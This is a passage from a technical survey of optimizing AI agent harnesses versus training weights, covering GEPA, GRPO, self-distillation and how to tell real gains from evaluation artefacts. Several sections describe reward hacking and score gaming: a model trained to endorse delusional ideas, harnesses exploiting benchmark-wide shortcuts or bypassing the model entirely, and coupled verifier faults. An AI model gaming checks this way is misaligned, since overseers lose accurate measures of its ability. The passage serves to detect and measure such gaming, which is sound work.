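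Over five runs of each method, median test accuracy on predicting whether conferences had accepted research papers rose from 0% to 71%. It stayed at 0% when the original improver made every change. A version of the DGM that people had adapted to the task reached 59%, but the difference from 71% was not statistically significant. The starting score is also misleading, because the first agent got 0% only by not giving its answers in the required format. Guessing in that format would have scored much higher.

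The most informative test moved the evolved improvers to a new subject, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. The evolved and original improvers started from the same simple agent and had 50 rounds each. The evolved improvers raised the median score by 62 points, while the original improver did not raise it at all. This is the comparison needed to show that an optimizer has itself improved. However, the starting agent again scored 0% because of its format, so some of the 62 points may come from the evolved improvers being better at noticing and repairing that fault.

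Longer runs reduced the advantage. When the agents could keep revising their improvers for 200 rounds, those that began with evolved improvers scored 64% and those that began from scratch scored 61%, a difference that could be chance. The evolved improvers seem to have helped agents improve sooner more than they raised the score agents could eventually reach. Another run started from an existing grader designed by people and raised accuracy on the full benchmark from 56.1% to 60.1%, which gives a better idea of the gain once the format works.

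The improvers had added logs of every version's scores and notes on what earlier changes had done. One note described one version as the most accurate but too harsh and a later one as better balanced, and suggested combining them. In VERSE, optimizers that could revise themselves while working with five different executors made similar additions. They built tools for finding causes, checks on drafts, and records of which fixes had lasted. Zhang and colleagues say their experiments have not established that improvement speeds up as it goes on.

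### Which model should do which job

A developer with one expensive model and one cheap model must decide which attempts the tasks and which improves the harness. *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) varied the model in each role separately on software repair, tool use and tasks that call for written skills.

They first had seven models act as optimizer for the same three executors. On each benchmark, the average gains from the best and worst optimizers differed by at most 3.1 points. The small Qwen3.5-9B produced the largest gain on the skills benchmark, 3.8 points, compared with 2.3 for Claude Opus 4.6. On one data-processing task, an Opus executor repeatedly failed to filter out irrelevant events. The skills that Qwen and Opus wrote contained the same sequence of steps, and either model's skill was enough for the executor to solve the task.

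A gap of 3.1 points is small compared with the differences between executors, but not compared with the gains. The ranking also changed with the benchmark, so it is hard to say that any optimizer was better overall. Qwen3-235B produced the largest average gain of the seven optimizers on software repair (8.2 points) and the smallest on tool use (0.6 points). The experiment may have understated the differences between optimizers, because it scored tasks while the harness was still changing, which gave early tasks little chance to benefit.

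The choice of executor mattered more. On software repair, Qwen3-235B gained 19.3 points with its best optimizer, while the stronger Opus 4.6 gained 2.6 and the weaker Qwen3-32B gained 4.4. Opus was already solving most of what it could. Qwen3-32B had plenty of room to improve, but it loaded relevant skills only 25% of the time, compared with about 96% for strong models. When weak models did load a skill, they also drifted from its instructions much faster as the task went on.

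These limits may apply mainly to written advice. The optimizers could edit skills and, on one benchmark, prompts and memory, but not tools or control code. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, the weakest of the three models in *Self-Harness*, still gained 19 to 30 points on every benchmark. One of its edits inserted a reminder right after a tool error, so the model didn't have to load a skill or remember an instruction from much earlier. With a weak executor, it makes sense to put rules into code wherever possible.

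Lin and colleagues changed the optimizer's model but kept its way of working fixed, and found only small differences. VERSE kept the model fixed and changed what the optimizer could do, which moved test accuracy by several points. The two results are compatible if optimizers mostly lack evidence rather than intelligence. A stronger model that reads the same ambiguous trace faces the same limit on its accuracy, but running a draft gives even a weaker model new information.

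The optimizer presumably needs some minimum level of ability, since STOP's improvers got worse with GPT-3.5, and Lee and colleagues think that Meta-Harness became practical only with the coding agents of early 2026. Neither study tested whether strong optimizers outperform weaker ones once they can run experiments, which takes more skill than summarising a trace. Until someone tests this, the results favour giving the better model to the executor and using the remaining budget to run drafts, including on tasks the agent already solves.

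## Choosing between weight and harness changes, or combining them

Training the weights and editing the harness can sometimes fix the same failure, as with the login bug. Developers without access to the weights can change only the harness. When both are possible, the choice depends on the failure, the price of a rollout and how long the change has to last.

### Grounds for choosing

Reinforcement learning usually needs far more rollouts than prompt optimization. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) applied both methods to Qwen3-30B-A3B on three tasks, and reinforcement learning took roughly 20 to 160 times as many executor calls as the prompt optimizer GEPA. Running 24,000 rollouts costs $240 at one cent each, but $48,000 at $2 each, a plausible price per rollout for a long software job.

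The kind of failure matters just as much. The login agent lacked only a procedure, which a harness edit could supply. An agent lacks competence if it does a necessary step badly even when told how. *When Reasoning Narrows the Move* (2026) used GEPA to optimize Qwen3-8B's prompt for tic-tac-toe. The best prompt raised the model's rating but left a clear gap in skill, and the number of different games it played in 200 fell from 96 to 6. The paper suggests that closing the gap requires weight updates, although this experiment didn't test any.

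Biddulph and Carroll also tested whether a readable prompt makes bad behaviour easier to catch and remove. In one task, they rewarded a model for endorsing delusional ideas, but only when the user trusted AI. GEPA's prompts often described this strategy explicitly, and deleting the description reduced the behaviour. Models trained on the same reward rarely mentioned the strategy in their written reasoning. The contrast may be smaller in other settings, because the researchers chose strategies that need no written reasoning and usually told GEPA's optimizer to look for them. A developer can undo training by restoring an earlier copy of the weights, but that also discards everything useful the model has learned since.

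A prompt can also be reused on a new model, whereas a weight update generally can't be applied to a model with a different architecture. When Agrawal and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 Mini the prompts that GEPA had written for Qwen3 8B, its average score rose from 53.0% to 62.0%. With prompts written for GPT-4.1 Mini itself, the score reached 65.2%.

Harness changes can increase or reduce the time and tokens an agent uses per task. In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026), a GEPA prompt raised a DeepSeek model's score on MATH-500 from 85.2% to 90.8% and cut the average response time by 30%, mainly by telling it to output only the final answer. *HarnessX* (2026) reports that token use per task fell by about 25% on GAIA, a set of research questions, but rose by about 60% on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks.

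Training can make a model forget earlier abilities, but new instructions in a harness can also interfere with old ones. An optimizer in *HarnessX* kept adding reminders to a telephone-company support agent. The agent's success rate rose from 89.5% to 100%, then fell to 80.7% as the reminders began to conflict. Replacing them reversed the drop.

### Two cases: search and mathematics

In *WHALE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave the small model Qwen3.5-2B two tasks that needed different remedies. One was answering questions by searching Wikipedia, and the other was solving competition mathematics with Python. They trained the weights on the model's own successes and used Meta-Harness to search for harnesses.

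In the search task, the model writes the query, but the harness controls which documents come back and how many. Harness search raised the share of rollouts that found a document containing the answer from 27% to 61%. It matched the best accuracy from weight training with 6% as many rollouts, not counting the optimizer's own work. The new retrieval code is also readable and could be tried with the next model. However, once a suitable document had been found, the trained model answered correctly up to 80% of the time, compared with 57% for harness search.

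In mathematics, harness search reached only 0.4% accuracy, while training reached 15.4%. The original model ran out of tokens on 96% of attempts. Adding length limits and a final-answer step to the harness didn't solve this, but training on the few attempts that finished correctly cut the rate to 31%. Part of the original model's problem was therefore that it wrote too much, and a limit above 8,192 tokens might have narrowed the accuracy gap between the two methods. Training still suits mathematics, because answers are easy to check and losing some other abilities is acceptable in a specialised model.

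Even here, the harness became worth changing after a little training. With the original model, 46,080 rollouts of harness search raised the share of responses with a readable final answer from 0% to 0.6%. After one short round of training, 4,608 rollouts raised it from 0.8% to 4.4%.

### GEPA against GRPO

In the best-known direct comparison, Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA and GRPO on six tasks with Qwen3 8B. GRPO used 24,000 rollouts on each task.

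| Task | Original | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, questions needing several articles | 42.3% | 43.3% | 62.3% | 6,871 |
| HoVer, finding evidence for claims | 35.3% | 38.7% | 52.3% | 7,051 |
| IFBench, exact instructions | 36.9% | 35.9% | 38.6% | 3,593 |
| PUPA, protecting private information | 80.8% | 86.7% | 91.9% | 2,426 |
| AIME 2025, mathematics | 27.3% | 38.0% | 32.0% | 1,839 |
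| LiveBench-Math | 48.7% | 51.3% | 52.0% | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.2% | 48.9% | 54.9% | 3,936 |

GEPA's average advantage of 6% in the abstract is in percentage points, and most of it comes from the first two tasks. On the other four, its average lead was only 0.7 points. The first two tasks both involve retrieving documents, and GEPA received written feedback naming the relevant documents the agent had missed. GRPO received only a score, so the experiment compares two kinds of feedback as well as two kinds of update.

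The claim that GEPA needs up to 35 times fewer rollouts than GRPO comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 rollouts. Counting the whole search, GEPA used 3 to 13 times fewer rollouts than GRPO, depending on the task.

The training sets had only 150 questions for each of the first three tasks and 45 for AIME, so GRPO's 24,000 rollouts came to 160 attempts per question on HotpotQA. Most of the training used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. The team tried several settings by hand, and training all the weights on a simplified version of HoVer left a similar gap. Still, these results cover only one 8-billion-parameter model with little training data.

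### Later comparisons

Several 2026 studies found that training the weights worked better than changing the harness. *VACE* (Qi, He and colleagues, 2026) trained the weights with GRPO and edited skills and other written guidance in the harness. *JoMoHa* (Wu, Lan and colleagues, 2026) trained one model to write harness code and another to do the tasks. Both used Qwen3.5-9B.

| Study and task | Harness only | Weights only | Both |
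|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, competition mathematics | 0.4% | 15.4% | 24.8% |
| Qi and colleagues, questions about documents | 35.3% | 38.8% | 45.3% |
| Qi and colleagues, business workflows (partial credit) | 61.6% | 66.1% | 75.2% |
| Wu and colleagues, ALFWorld | 80.5% | 89.5% | 97.0% |

Prompt search can also yield no improvement. In *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026), GEPA searched for a prompt that would make Qwen3-8B endorse users' actions in the same cases as human respondents did. After about 8,000 evaluations, it had not found a prompt better than the original.

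But a harness-only score depends heavily on the optimizer and the test. On ALFWorld, *HarnessX* reports 97.0% for Qwen3.5-9B with harness changes alone, the same as the combined result from Wu and colleagues. It used the much stronger Claude Opus 4.6 as the optimizer, allowed two attempts per task, and measured the score on the same tasks it used for the search. The table therefore supports trying both kinds of change, but it doesn't establish that training is generally better.

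### SIA: edit the harness, then train

In SIA (Hebbar et al., May 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 writes an initial harness for the open model gpt-oss-120b from a task description. After each run, Sonnet reads the traces and scores in a separate call, then either rewrites the harness or chooses a reinforcement learning algorithm and trains gpt-oss-120b with LoRA.

The design allows it to switch back and forth, but on all three reported tasks it edited the harness until the gains stalled and then trained the weights.

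| Task | Initial | Harness edits | Harness edits, then training | Best earlier result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LawBench, choosing among 191 criminal charges | 13.5% | 50.0% | 70.1% | 45.0% |
| TriMul program, reward (1,500 / microseconds) | 0.105 | 0.120 | 1.475 | 1.292 |
| Removing noise from cell data (higher is better) | 0.048 | 0.241 | 0.289 | 0.240 |

On LawBench, harness edits built a conventional text classifier and tuned its settings. Training with PPO then improved the classification programs the model wrote. On TriMul, harness edits cut the running time only to 12,483 microseconds, and training with the entropic objective reduced it to 1,017. On the cell data, training with GRPO soon led the model to add two lines of code that round the results to non-negative whole numbers.

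Hebbar and colleagues' experiment can't establish their claim that training supplied knowledge no harness could. Two lines of rounding code, for example, would fit easily into a harness. The experiment also had no weights-only condition, so it's unknown how much training would have achieved with the initial harness. The nearest comparison is TTT-Discover, which trained the same model with the same objective and reached a TriMul reward of 1.292 without searching for a better harness. Training and reusing earlier solutions may therefore have been enough to produce most of SIA's gain on that task.

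The conditions also differed in compute, since the combined runs used all the computation of the harness-only runs plus the training. For LawBench, the paper describes each training rollout as a program "executed against the test split". If those runs supplied the rewards, the model trained on feedback from the test answers, and 70.1% is not a reliable measure of performance on new cases.

Qi and colleagues ran the missing control on other tasks. They followed SIA's order with their own optimizers, first finding the best harness and then training with it fixed. This scored 65.4% on business workflows, slightly below the 66.1% from training alone. On document questions it scored 40.7%, compared with 38.8% from training alone, a difference of two questions out of 109.

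### Alternating in smaller steps

In 2024, Dilara Soylu, Christopher Potts and Omar Khattab introduced BetterTogether, which combined the two kinds of update by alternating between tuning a system's prompts and fine-tuning its weights. Kim and colleagues extended this alternation to the rest of the harness. In each cycle, they train the model on 60% of the training data and then run six rounds of harness search. Limiting the search to prompts lowered the best score by 4 to 13 points, depending on the task.

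Short phases worked better than long ones. One long phase of training followed by one long harness search reached 43.0% on search questions and 15.6% in mathematics, while alternating between shorter phases of each reached 48.3% and 24.8%. Shortening the training phase to 20% of the data raised these scores to 50.1% and 28.3%. But when each cycle also had only two rounds of harness search, the mathematics run became unstable after adopting a harness that had scored well by luck. All these figures are somewhat optimistic because the team used test scores to choose each run's best point.

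Qi and colleagues also alternate between training the model and changing the harness, but they test every new harness with the newly trained model before using it for more training. Of 44 proposed harnesses, 17 lowered the validation score. With the check, final scores were 45.3% on document questions and 75.2% on business workflows, compared with 40.7% and 68.3% when every proposal was accepted. Training can also lower the score, and the check covers only the harness. On document questions, the validation score reached 60.4% during the run but ended at 47.2%.

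*HarnessX* updates the weights and the harness from the same rollouts, so training the model requires no extra ones. Its version of GRPO compares attempts at the same task made with different harnesses. Suppose two attempts with the old harness fail and two with the new one succeed. Grouping the attempts by harness would give no gradient, but a combined group gives the successes an advantage of +1 and the failures −1. Some of that credit may belong to the new harness rather than the model's choices.

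Adding this training raised Qwen3.5-9B's best score from 37.4% to 41.7% on GAIA and from 49.0% to 54.0% on WebShop, a simulated shopping site. Each gain is only about four or five tasks, and it was measured on the same tasks used for improvement. This comparison also lacks a weights-only condition.

### Turning written feedback into weights

Written feedback can also train the weights directly. In *self-distillation*, a model learns to do unaided what it can already do with help. *Fisher-Informed Recalibration for Feedback-Based On-Policy Self-Distillation of LLMs* (2026) describes a common version.

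1. The model, called the *student*, answers a task x.
2. A critic or program returns written feedback c on the answer.
3. A slowly updated copy of the model, the *teacher*, receives the feedback and assigns new probabilities to each token of the student's answer.
4. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, although the student never receives the feedback.

For an answer y, the loss to reduce is

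L = the sum over t of KL(p_student(· | x, y_<t) ‖ p_teacher(· | x, c, y_<t)).

Suppose after editing the login code, the student gives "submit" a probability of 80% and "run the tests" 20%. The teacher, which has the crash message in its prompt, gives them 10% and 90%. Training shifts the student towards running the tests. Where the student and teacher already agree, the loss is zero, so sensible steps in a failed rollout aren't penalized as they would be under GRPO.

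*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* similarly has the model write a second answer after criticism, then trains it to produce such answers on the first attempt. Skill-SD, from *A Brief Overview* (2026), turns an agent's traces into written skills and gives them only to the teacher. Training then builds the skills into the weights, much as MASS trained its workflows into the model.

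The feedback has to follow the student's own reasoning. In *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, Kara and Ersoy (2026) found that step-by-step criticism of that reasoning beat GRPO by 16.1 points and distillation from a reference solution by 5.3. A reference solution usually takes a different route, so training on it pushes the student to change correct steps as well as wrong ones. The teacher must also interpret the feedback correctly. *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters* (2026) therefore adds a second objective that trains the model to predict the feedback its actions will produce. If the teacher misinterprets an error message, training puts the mistake into the weights, where it is harder to find than a bad line in a prompt.

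### How the two updates come to depend on each other

A harness that suits one version of a model can make the next one perform worse. Wu and colleagues saw this in a run that alternated long training phases for the two models. Success on ALFWorld rose from 83.0% to 90.5%, then fell to 78.5%, 48.5% and 31.5%. To find out why, they tested two successive versions of the model that does the tasks, each with and without the same saved harness.

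| Model | Without the harness | With the harness |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | 82.5% | 78.5% |
| Later version | 48.0% | 31.0% |

With the harness, success fell by 47.5 points. The model's own decline accounts for 34.5 points, and the remaining 13 come from a worse fit between model and harness. In one task, the agent had to clean a sponge and put it on a cart. Because of a bug, the harness didn't register that the sponge had been cleaned and kept sending the agent back to clean it. The earlier model succeeded anyway, but the later one ran out of turns. Without the harness, the later model finished in 14 turns. Training under bad guidance may also have caused some of the model's own decline, though the test can't separate that from ordinary training problems.

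The final method updates both models from the same rollouts, gives the task model extra updates, and adjusts each model's training for how much the other has changed. It reached 97.0%. Joint training without these adjustments reached 88.5%, slightly below training the weights alone.

Both updates can also come to rely on the same fault in the verifier. Suppose the login verifier counts skipped tests as passed. A harness edit deletes unused packages before submission, including one that the missing-password test needs. The verifier skips that test and the score rises from 50% to 60%, so the edit is accepted. Training then rewards patches that ignore missing passwords, and the score climbs to 70%. If someone removes the harness edit, the test runs again and the score drops to 40%. Restoring only the old weights lowers it to 60%. A rule that accepts only higher scores would reject either repair.

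Hebbar and colleagues describe this risk as a coupled form of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once it is a target. The updates can produce a model and harness that score well together but do badly if either changes. Checking each change on separate validation tasks won't reveal a shared fault if the same verifier also scores those tasks.

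## Checking whether a higher score is a real improvement

A score can rise by chance even when the verifier is sound. Terminal-Bench 2, on which several teams searched for better harnesses, has only 89 tasks. If an agent solves 70% of them, the standard error of its score is

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 89) = 0.049,

or 4.9 points. This is roughly how far the score would typically be from the agent's success rate on an unlimited supply of similar tasks. If two equally good agents each had their own sample of 89 tasks, the gap between their scores would have a standard error of 6.9 points, which is more than many of the gains in earlier sections.

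Part of this error comes from which tasks happen to be in the benchmark, and the rest from luck in the rollouts. Suppose the agent always solves 50 of the 89 tasks, never solves 15, and solves the other 24 half the time. Its score still averages 70%, but repeated runs vary by only 2.8 points because just 24 results can change. Running every task five times and averaging would cut that variation to 1.2 points. Measuring how the agent does on other tasks would still require a larger benchmark.

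As in prompt search, picking the best of several candidates favours lucky scores. Suppose a search produces 20 harnesses that all have a true success rate of 40%, and scores each one independently on 50 tasks. Each score has a standard error of 6.9 points, and the highest of the 20 is on average 1.87 standard errors above the true rate, or about 53%. The winner would still average 40% on new tasks, so the whole 13-point gain came from the selection.

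### Comparing two agents fairly

Testing both agents on the same tasks removes much of the noise, since a hard task counts against both. Suppose both agents solve 55 of the 89 tasks and both fail 18, while only the new agent solves 11 and only the old one solves 5. The new agent then solves 66 tasks and the old one 60, a difference of 6.7 percentage points. The standard error of this difference is 6.8 points if the two scores are treated as unrelated, but 4.4 points with a paired calculation, which compares the results task by task.

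The lead could still be luck. If the agents were equally good, each of the 16 tasks on which they differ would be like a coin toss, and 16 tosses split 11 to 5 or more unevenly 21% of the time (McNemar's exact test). The new agent would have to win 13 of the 16 to pass the usual 5% threshold. If results differ on 18% of tasks, as they do here, you need about 560 tasks for an 80% chance of detecting a true five-point gain.

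A reasonable procedure is as follows.

1. Before the search, divide the tasks at random into search, validation and test sets. Write down the rule for accepting a change, the number of runs per task and how to count crashed runs.
2. Run the old and new agents on the same validation tasks, equally often and with the same budget. Alternate between them so that a slow server affects both.
3. Accept the change only if the paired gain exceeds the margin in the rule.
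4. When the search ends, rerun the winner and the original agent. Estimate the gain from these new runs and ignore the scores that picked the winner.
5. Freeze the winner, open the test set once, and report the gain with its uncertainty, even if it is zero.

If the developers change the agent after seeing the test result, the test set has become another validation set, and they need new tasks for the final measurement.

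Whether crashed runs are rerun or counted as failures can affect the score more than the choice of harness. In *DarwinX*, Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested several harnesses on 41 tasks. Server problems caused 12 to 17 errors per harness in the first test, and most of the harnesses solved another 5 to 10 tasks when the failed trials were rerun.

The margin in step 3 involves a trade-off. Two standard errors would be about nine points in the example, which would reject most real improvements, while a smaller margin lets in lucky edits. DarwinX, the method in that paper, handles this in two stages. If Δ_t is the change in the success rate on task t, a new harness enters the search when

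the sum of all Δ_t > 0, and the sum of all losses ≤ δ,

where δ is a small tolerance. Before later edits can build on the new harness, it has to repeat its results in further runs, including on tasks that its ancestors solved. The retest is worth its cost, since half of the changes in task results in the VERSE experiments disappeared on a rerun.

### How repeated submissions leak a hidden test set

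A public leaderboard reuses its test set, scoring every submission against the same hidden answers. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that exploits this reuse without any knowledge of the task. Suppose the hidden answers are 4,000 yes-or-no labels. The attacker submits random guesses, keeps every submission that scores at least 50%, and takes a majority vote among those for each label. The kept submissions match only about 50.6% of the hidden answers on average, but the vote combines their small advantages. After 1,000 submissions, the vote would score about 61% on the leaderboard and still only 50% on any other data.

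With k submissions and n test labels, the score inflation grows as √(k/n). Even when nobody is trying to game the test, a search can leak information in the same way, because an optimizer that keeps whatever scores higher also collects small accidental agreements with the test set. After the first score comes back, the next candidate depends on the test data, so the usual standard error formulas no longer apply.

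Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder mechanism, reports a new score only if it beats the participant's previous best by a set margin.

1. The leaderboard scores the new submission privately.
2. If the score beats the previous best by more than the margin, the leaderboard publishes it, rounded to a multiple of the margin.
3. Otherwise, it shows the previous best again.

With a margin of one point and a previous best of 70%, a submission that scores 71.8% appears as 72%. Submissions that score 70.6% and 50% both return 70%, so the participant can't tell them apart. The random-guess attack fails because it depends on knowing which guesses scored slightly above average. The displayed score can also rise at most about 100 times, however many submissions arrive, so the participant learns little about the hidden answers.

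Blum and Hardt prove that the error of the displayed score grows at most in proportion to (log k / n)^(1/3). Going from a thousand submissions to a million raises this limit by 26%, whereas √(k/n) becomes 32 times as large. They also replayed 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle competition, and the Ladder's rankings were almost the same as the originals. Little overfitting had occurred in that competition, possibly because participants who only check whether they have clearly beaten their previous best are already following the Ladder's rule.

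The guarantee is less useful for agents because the limit is 3.6 times as large with 89 tasks as with 4,000 labels. One version of the Ladder sets its own margin, equal to one standard error of the paired difference. A submission no better than the previous best would exceed that margin about one time in seven, so a harness search that tests dozens of candidates will still accept some by luck. The Ladder also assumes that each participant has one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of test examples needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

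*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes a *reusable holdout* for developers who have both a search set and a hidden set. Its algorithm, Thresholdout, compares a candidate's scores on the two sets. If a harness scores 72% on the search set and 71% on the hidden set, the developer learns only that the two scores are close. If it scores 85% and 71%, the developer learns that the harness has overfitted and receives its hidden-set score with random noise added. The number of questions that Thresholdout can safely answer grows exponentially with the size of the hidden set, as long as the developer doesn't overfit too often.

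Neither method helps if a company can test many versions in private and publish only the best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found this practice on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. Meta tested 27 private variants there before releasing Llama 4. If 27 variants are equally good, the best score will be about two standard errors too high on average.

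Some companies also received far more of Arena's data than others. In a controlled experiment, increasing the share of Arena data in a model's training set from zero to 70% raised its win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9%. Singh and colleagues recommend publishing the score of every variant and limiting how many a company can test at once, for example to three. Several of them work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, but this conflict of interest doesn't change the fact that picking the best of many scores biases the result.

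### More attempts or a better harness

A harness search runs the agent many times, so it should at least beat simpler ways of using the same computation. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, July 2026) makes this comparison on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a corrected version of the same 89 tasks. It uses AHE for the search, with the part that looks up existing harnesses switched off. Each method got five attempts or rounds. The figures are averages over two runs each of Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini.

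| Method | Pass@1 without the tests | Pass@1 with the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Starting harness, one attempt | 68.2% | 67.6% |
| Five independent attempts (parallel sampling) | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Revising the answer | 69.3% | 76.9% |
| Harness search across all tasks | 67.4% | 69.7% |
| Revising the harness separately for each task | 71.8% | 75.5% |

In the right-hand column, each method could use the benchmark's own unit tests, so the 82.0% for parallel sampling is a pass@5 score. On a new task without tests, the model would have to choose among its own attempts, an approach that scored 72.3%. Harness search also produces a harness that works with one attempt per task, while parallel sampling needs five every time.

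A gain of 2.1 points is very small for a search that had access to the test results of the tasks it was scored on. Two measurements of the same starting harness with GPT-5.4 mini differed by 2.5 points.

Wang and colleagues then used 45 tasks for the search, 10 for validation and 34 for the test. The average test score across the three models was 63.2% both before and after the search, and the individual models' scores changed by +1.2, 0.0 and −1.4 points. This is evidence against a large gain, but 34 tasks are too few to rule out a five-point gain.

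Harness changes did much better in long games. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of visual games whose rules the agent has to discover by playing, and agents score higher for finishing levels in fewer moves. With Claude Opus 4.8 and the same budget of 2,000 actions, the average score was 43.3 with a fixed harness and 77.5 with one revised during play. The score rose in 19 of the 25 games and fell in 4. With GPT-5.6 Terra, the average rose from 21.1 to 38.2. The agents wrote tools for comparing successive screens and marking routes, which a standard harness doesn't include. On five longer strategy and adventure games, the gains were smaller, from 48.3 to 54.7 with Opus and from 45.9 to 49.8 with GPT-5.4.

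In these experiments, the agent adapted its harness to each game separately. The results are good evidence that editing the harness can beat retrying with a fixed one when a task is unfamiliar and gives detailed feedback. The experiments don't test whether a harness edited for one game helps in another.

### Splitting a gain into three parts

Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, estimate how much of a search gain comes from overfitting and how much from extra computation. They score two additional harnesses. One is the starting harness H₀ with as much computation per task as the improved harness Ĥ uses, for example through repeated attempts and a vote. The other is Ĥ with its benchmark-specific shortcuts disabled. With S for the score on the search set, the three parts are

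T = S(H₀ with extra computation) − S(H₀)

O = S(Ĥ) − S(Ĥ without shortcuts)

G = S(Ĥ without shortcuts) − S(H₀ with extra computation).

The whole gain is the sum of T, the part due to test-time scaling, O, the part due to overfitting, and G, the remainder. Suppose a search raises the score from 40% to 70%. If the starting harness reaches 48% with extra computation, T is 8 points. If the improved harness falls to 60% without its shortcuts, O is 10 points, which leaves 12 for G. An AI agent looks for the shortcuts and proposes the smallest edit that disables each one, and a person reviews its work. They will miss some shortcuts, so the measured O is a minimum and the measured G is a maximum.

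The most extreme case came from running Meta-Harness on ALFWorld with a small model (0.8 billion parameters). The harness grew from 66 lines of code to 503 and solved every search task, but it never called the model. It had become an ordinary program that used a table of the usual locations of 47 kinds of object and fixed recipes, such as using the fridge to cool something. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote it, perhaps partly from prior knowledge of ALFWorld. Such a program can complete ALFWorld tasks at little cost, but its score is not evidence of a better agent.

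Gains were statistically significant in 21 of 25 combinations of model, benchmark and search method. On average, overfitting accounted for 54% of the gain and extra computation for 14%. The published results are less uniform when grouped by benchmark.

| Benchmark | Combinations | Overfitting | Extra computation | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, household tasks | 6 | 89% | 0% | 11% |
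| LiveMath, multiple-choice mathematics | 7 | 83% | 7% | 10% |
| CREATE, producing varied ideas | 3 | 0% | 75% | 25% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repair | 5 | 5% | 6% | 90% |

The 54% reflects the choice of benchmarks as well as the search methods. ALFWorld and LiveMath have patterns that are easy to exploit, and CREATE gives higher scores to longer lists of good answers, which an agent can produce by making more model calls.

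A large remainder doesn't guarantee a better agent either. In two of the software-repair runs, the remainder was 100% of the gain, yet the new harness did worse than the old one on held-out tasks. The formula doesn't account for selection luck, so a score that was high by chance still counts toward G. Choosing the harness by its validation score helped on average, but across 16 Meta-Harness runs, it raised the held-out score in 10 and lowered it in 6.

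### Shortcuts that survive a held-out test

Held-out tasks can expose memorised answers to individual questions, but not a trick that works throughout the benchmark. In 21 of the 35 LiveMath questions used for the search, for example, one option states that another option is correct but that a stronger result can be proven, and this option was always the right answer. All three search methods discovered this pattern. The held-out questions had the same pattern, so the harness for the 0.8-billion-parameter model correctly answered all 53 questions with such an option, but only 22 of the 71 without one. This difference isn't visible in its overall held-out score of 60%.

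Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Bad Genius*, look for such benchmark-wide shortcuts by changing how a benchmark presents its tasks, while keeping the questions, answers and scoring the same. They then calculate

lost gain = gain in the original format − gain in the changed format.

Measuring the gain in both formats matters because the new format may also be harder for the starting harness. The clearest test used Syn-Ledger, a set of artificial bookkeeping tasks with planted shortcuts that the team could remove. On 208 held-out tasks, a search method called HarnessEvolve raised the score from 81.9% to 93.6%. Without the shortcuts, the starting harness scored 15.2% and the improved one 18.3%. The gain fell from 11.7 points to about 3, even though the original scores came from a proper held-out test.

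The team's method, CHASE, makes this test part of the search. One agent edits the harness, and another looks for a change to the task format that removes the gain. If automatic checks confirm that the new format leaves the tasks themselves unchanged, and the gain also disappears on fresh tasks, later harnesses must keep their gains in that format too. CHASE scored 87.2% on the original tasks, lower than HarnessEvolve, but 38.3% with the shortcuts removed.

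The evidence from real benchmarks is weaker. When the team changed the layout of the bug reports and the order of fields in tool results on SWE-Bench Pro, HarnessEvolve's gain fell from 8.6 points to 3.8, while CHASE's fell from 11.4 to 10.5. But there were 21 test tasks with five runs each, so HarnessEvolve's drop amounts to five of the 105 runs. On OfficeQA, which asks questions about US Treasury documents, neither method gained more than 1.5 points on the test tasks in the original format.

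### Searches whose gains carried over

Other teams did find gains on new tasks. In *Harness Compass*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) searched on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and tested on the other 450. Their method, HarnessCompass, rejects any edit that names a particular task, test or file, and requires each piece of advice to say when it applies. With GPT-5.4, the held-out score rose from 51.6% to 60.4%, compared with 54.7% for AHE. The standard error of such a difference on 450 tasks is at most about 3.3 points, so HarnessCompass's 8.8-point gain is hard to attribute to chance, but AHE's 3.1-point gain could be due to chance.

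The ban on task-specific edits accounted for most of the gain, raising the held-out score to 58.4% on its own. Adding the agent's comments on what made the harness hard to use raised the search score by four points but lowered the held-out score to 55.8%. The full method, which makes code edits and advice edits separately and then merges the useful ones, raised the held-out score to 60.4%. The finished harness also raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's held-out score from 70.2% to 73.6%.

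However, the team had turned off the models' extended reasoning. Lin and colleagues had measured 75.2% for GPT-5.4 on the same benchmark with only a shell tool, so the new harness may have partly made up for the missing reasoning.

DarwinX reports results on tasks that differ to varying degrees from those used in the search. On TerminalWorld, another set of command-line tasks, the score on the search tasks reached 100%, but the score on held-out tasks rose only from 25 to 28 of 41. Even if the new harness gained three tasks and lost none, two equally good harnesses would produce a 3–0 split in either direction a quarter of the time.

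On WebArena-Infinity, a set of tasks in simulated web applications, success on 1,260 tasks rose from 43.5% to 93.0% after a search on 300 separate artificial tasks. These figures exclude successes that broke the rules. The gain is far too large to be luck, but the starting harness left a lot to fix because it was built for coding and had only just gained control of a browser. An existing browser harness, which is a more suitable starting point, scored 86.1% with the same model. Measured from there, the gain is about seven points.

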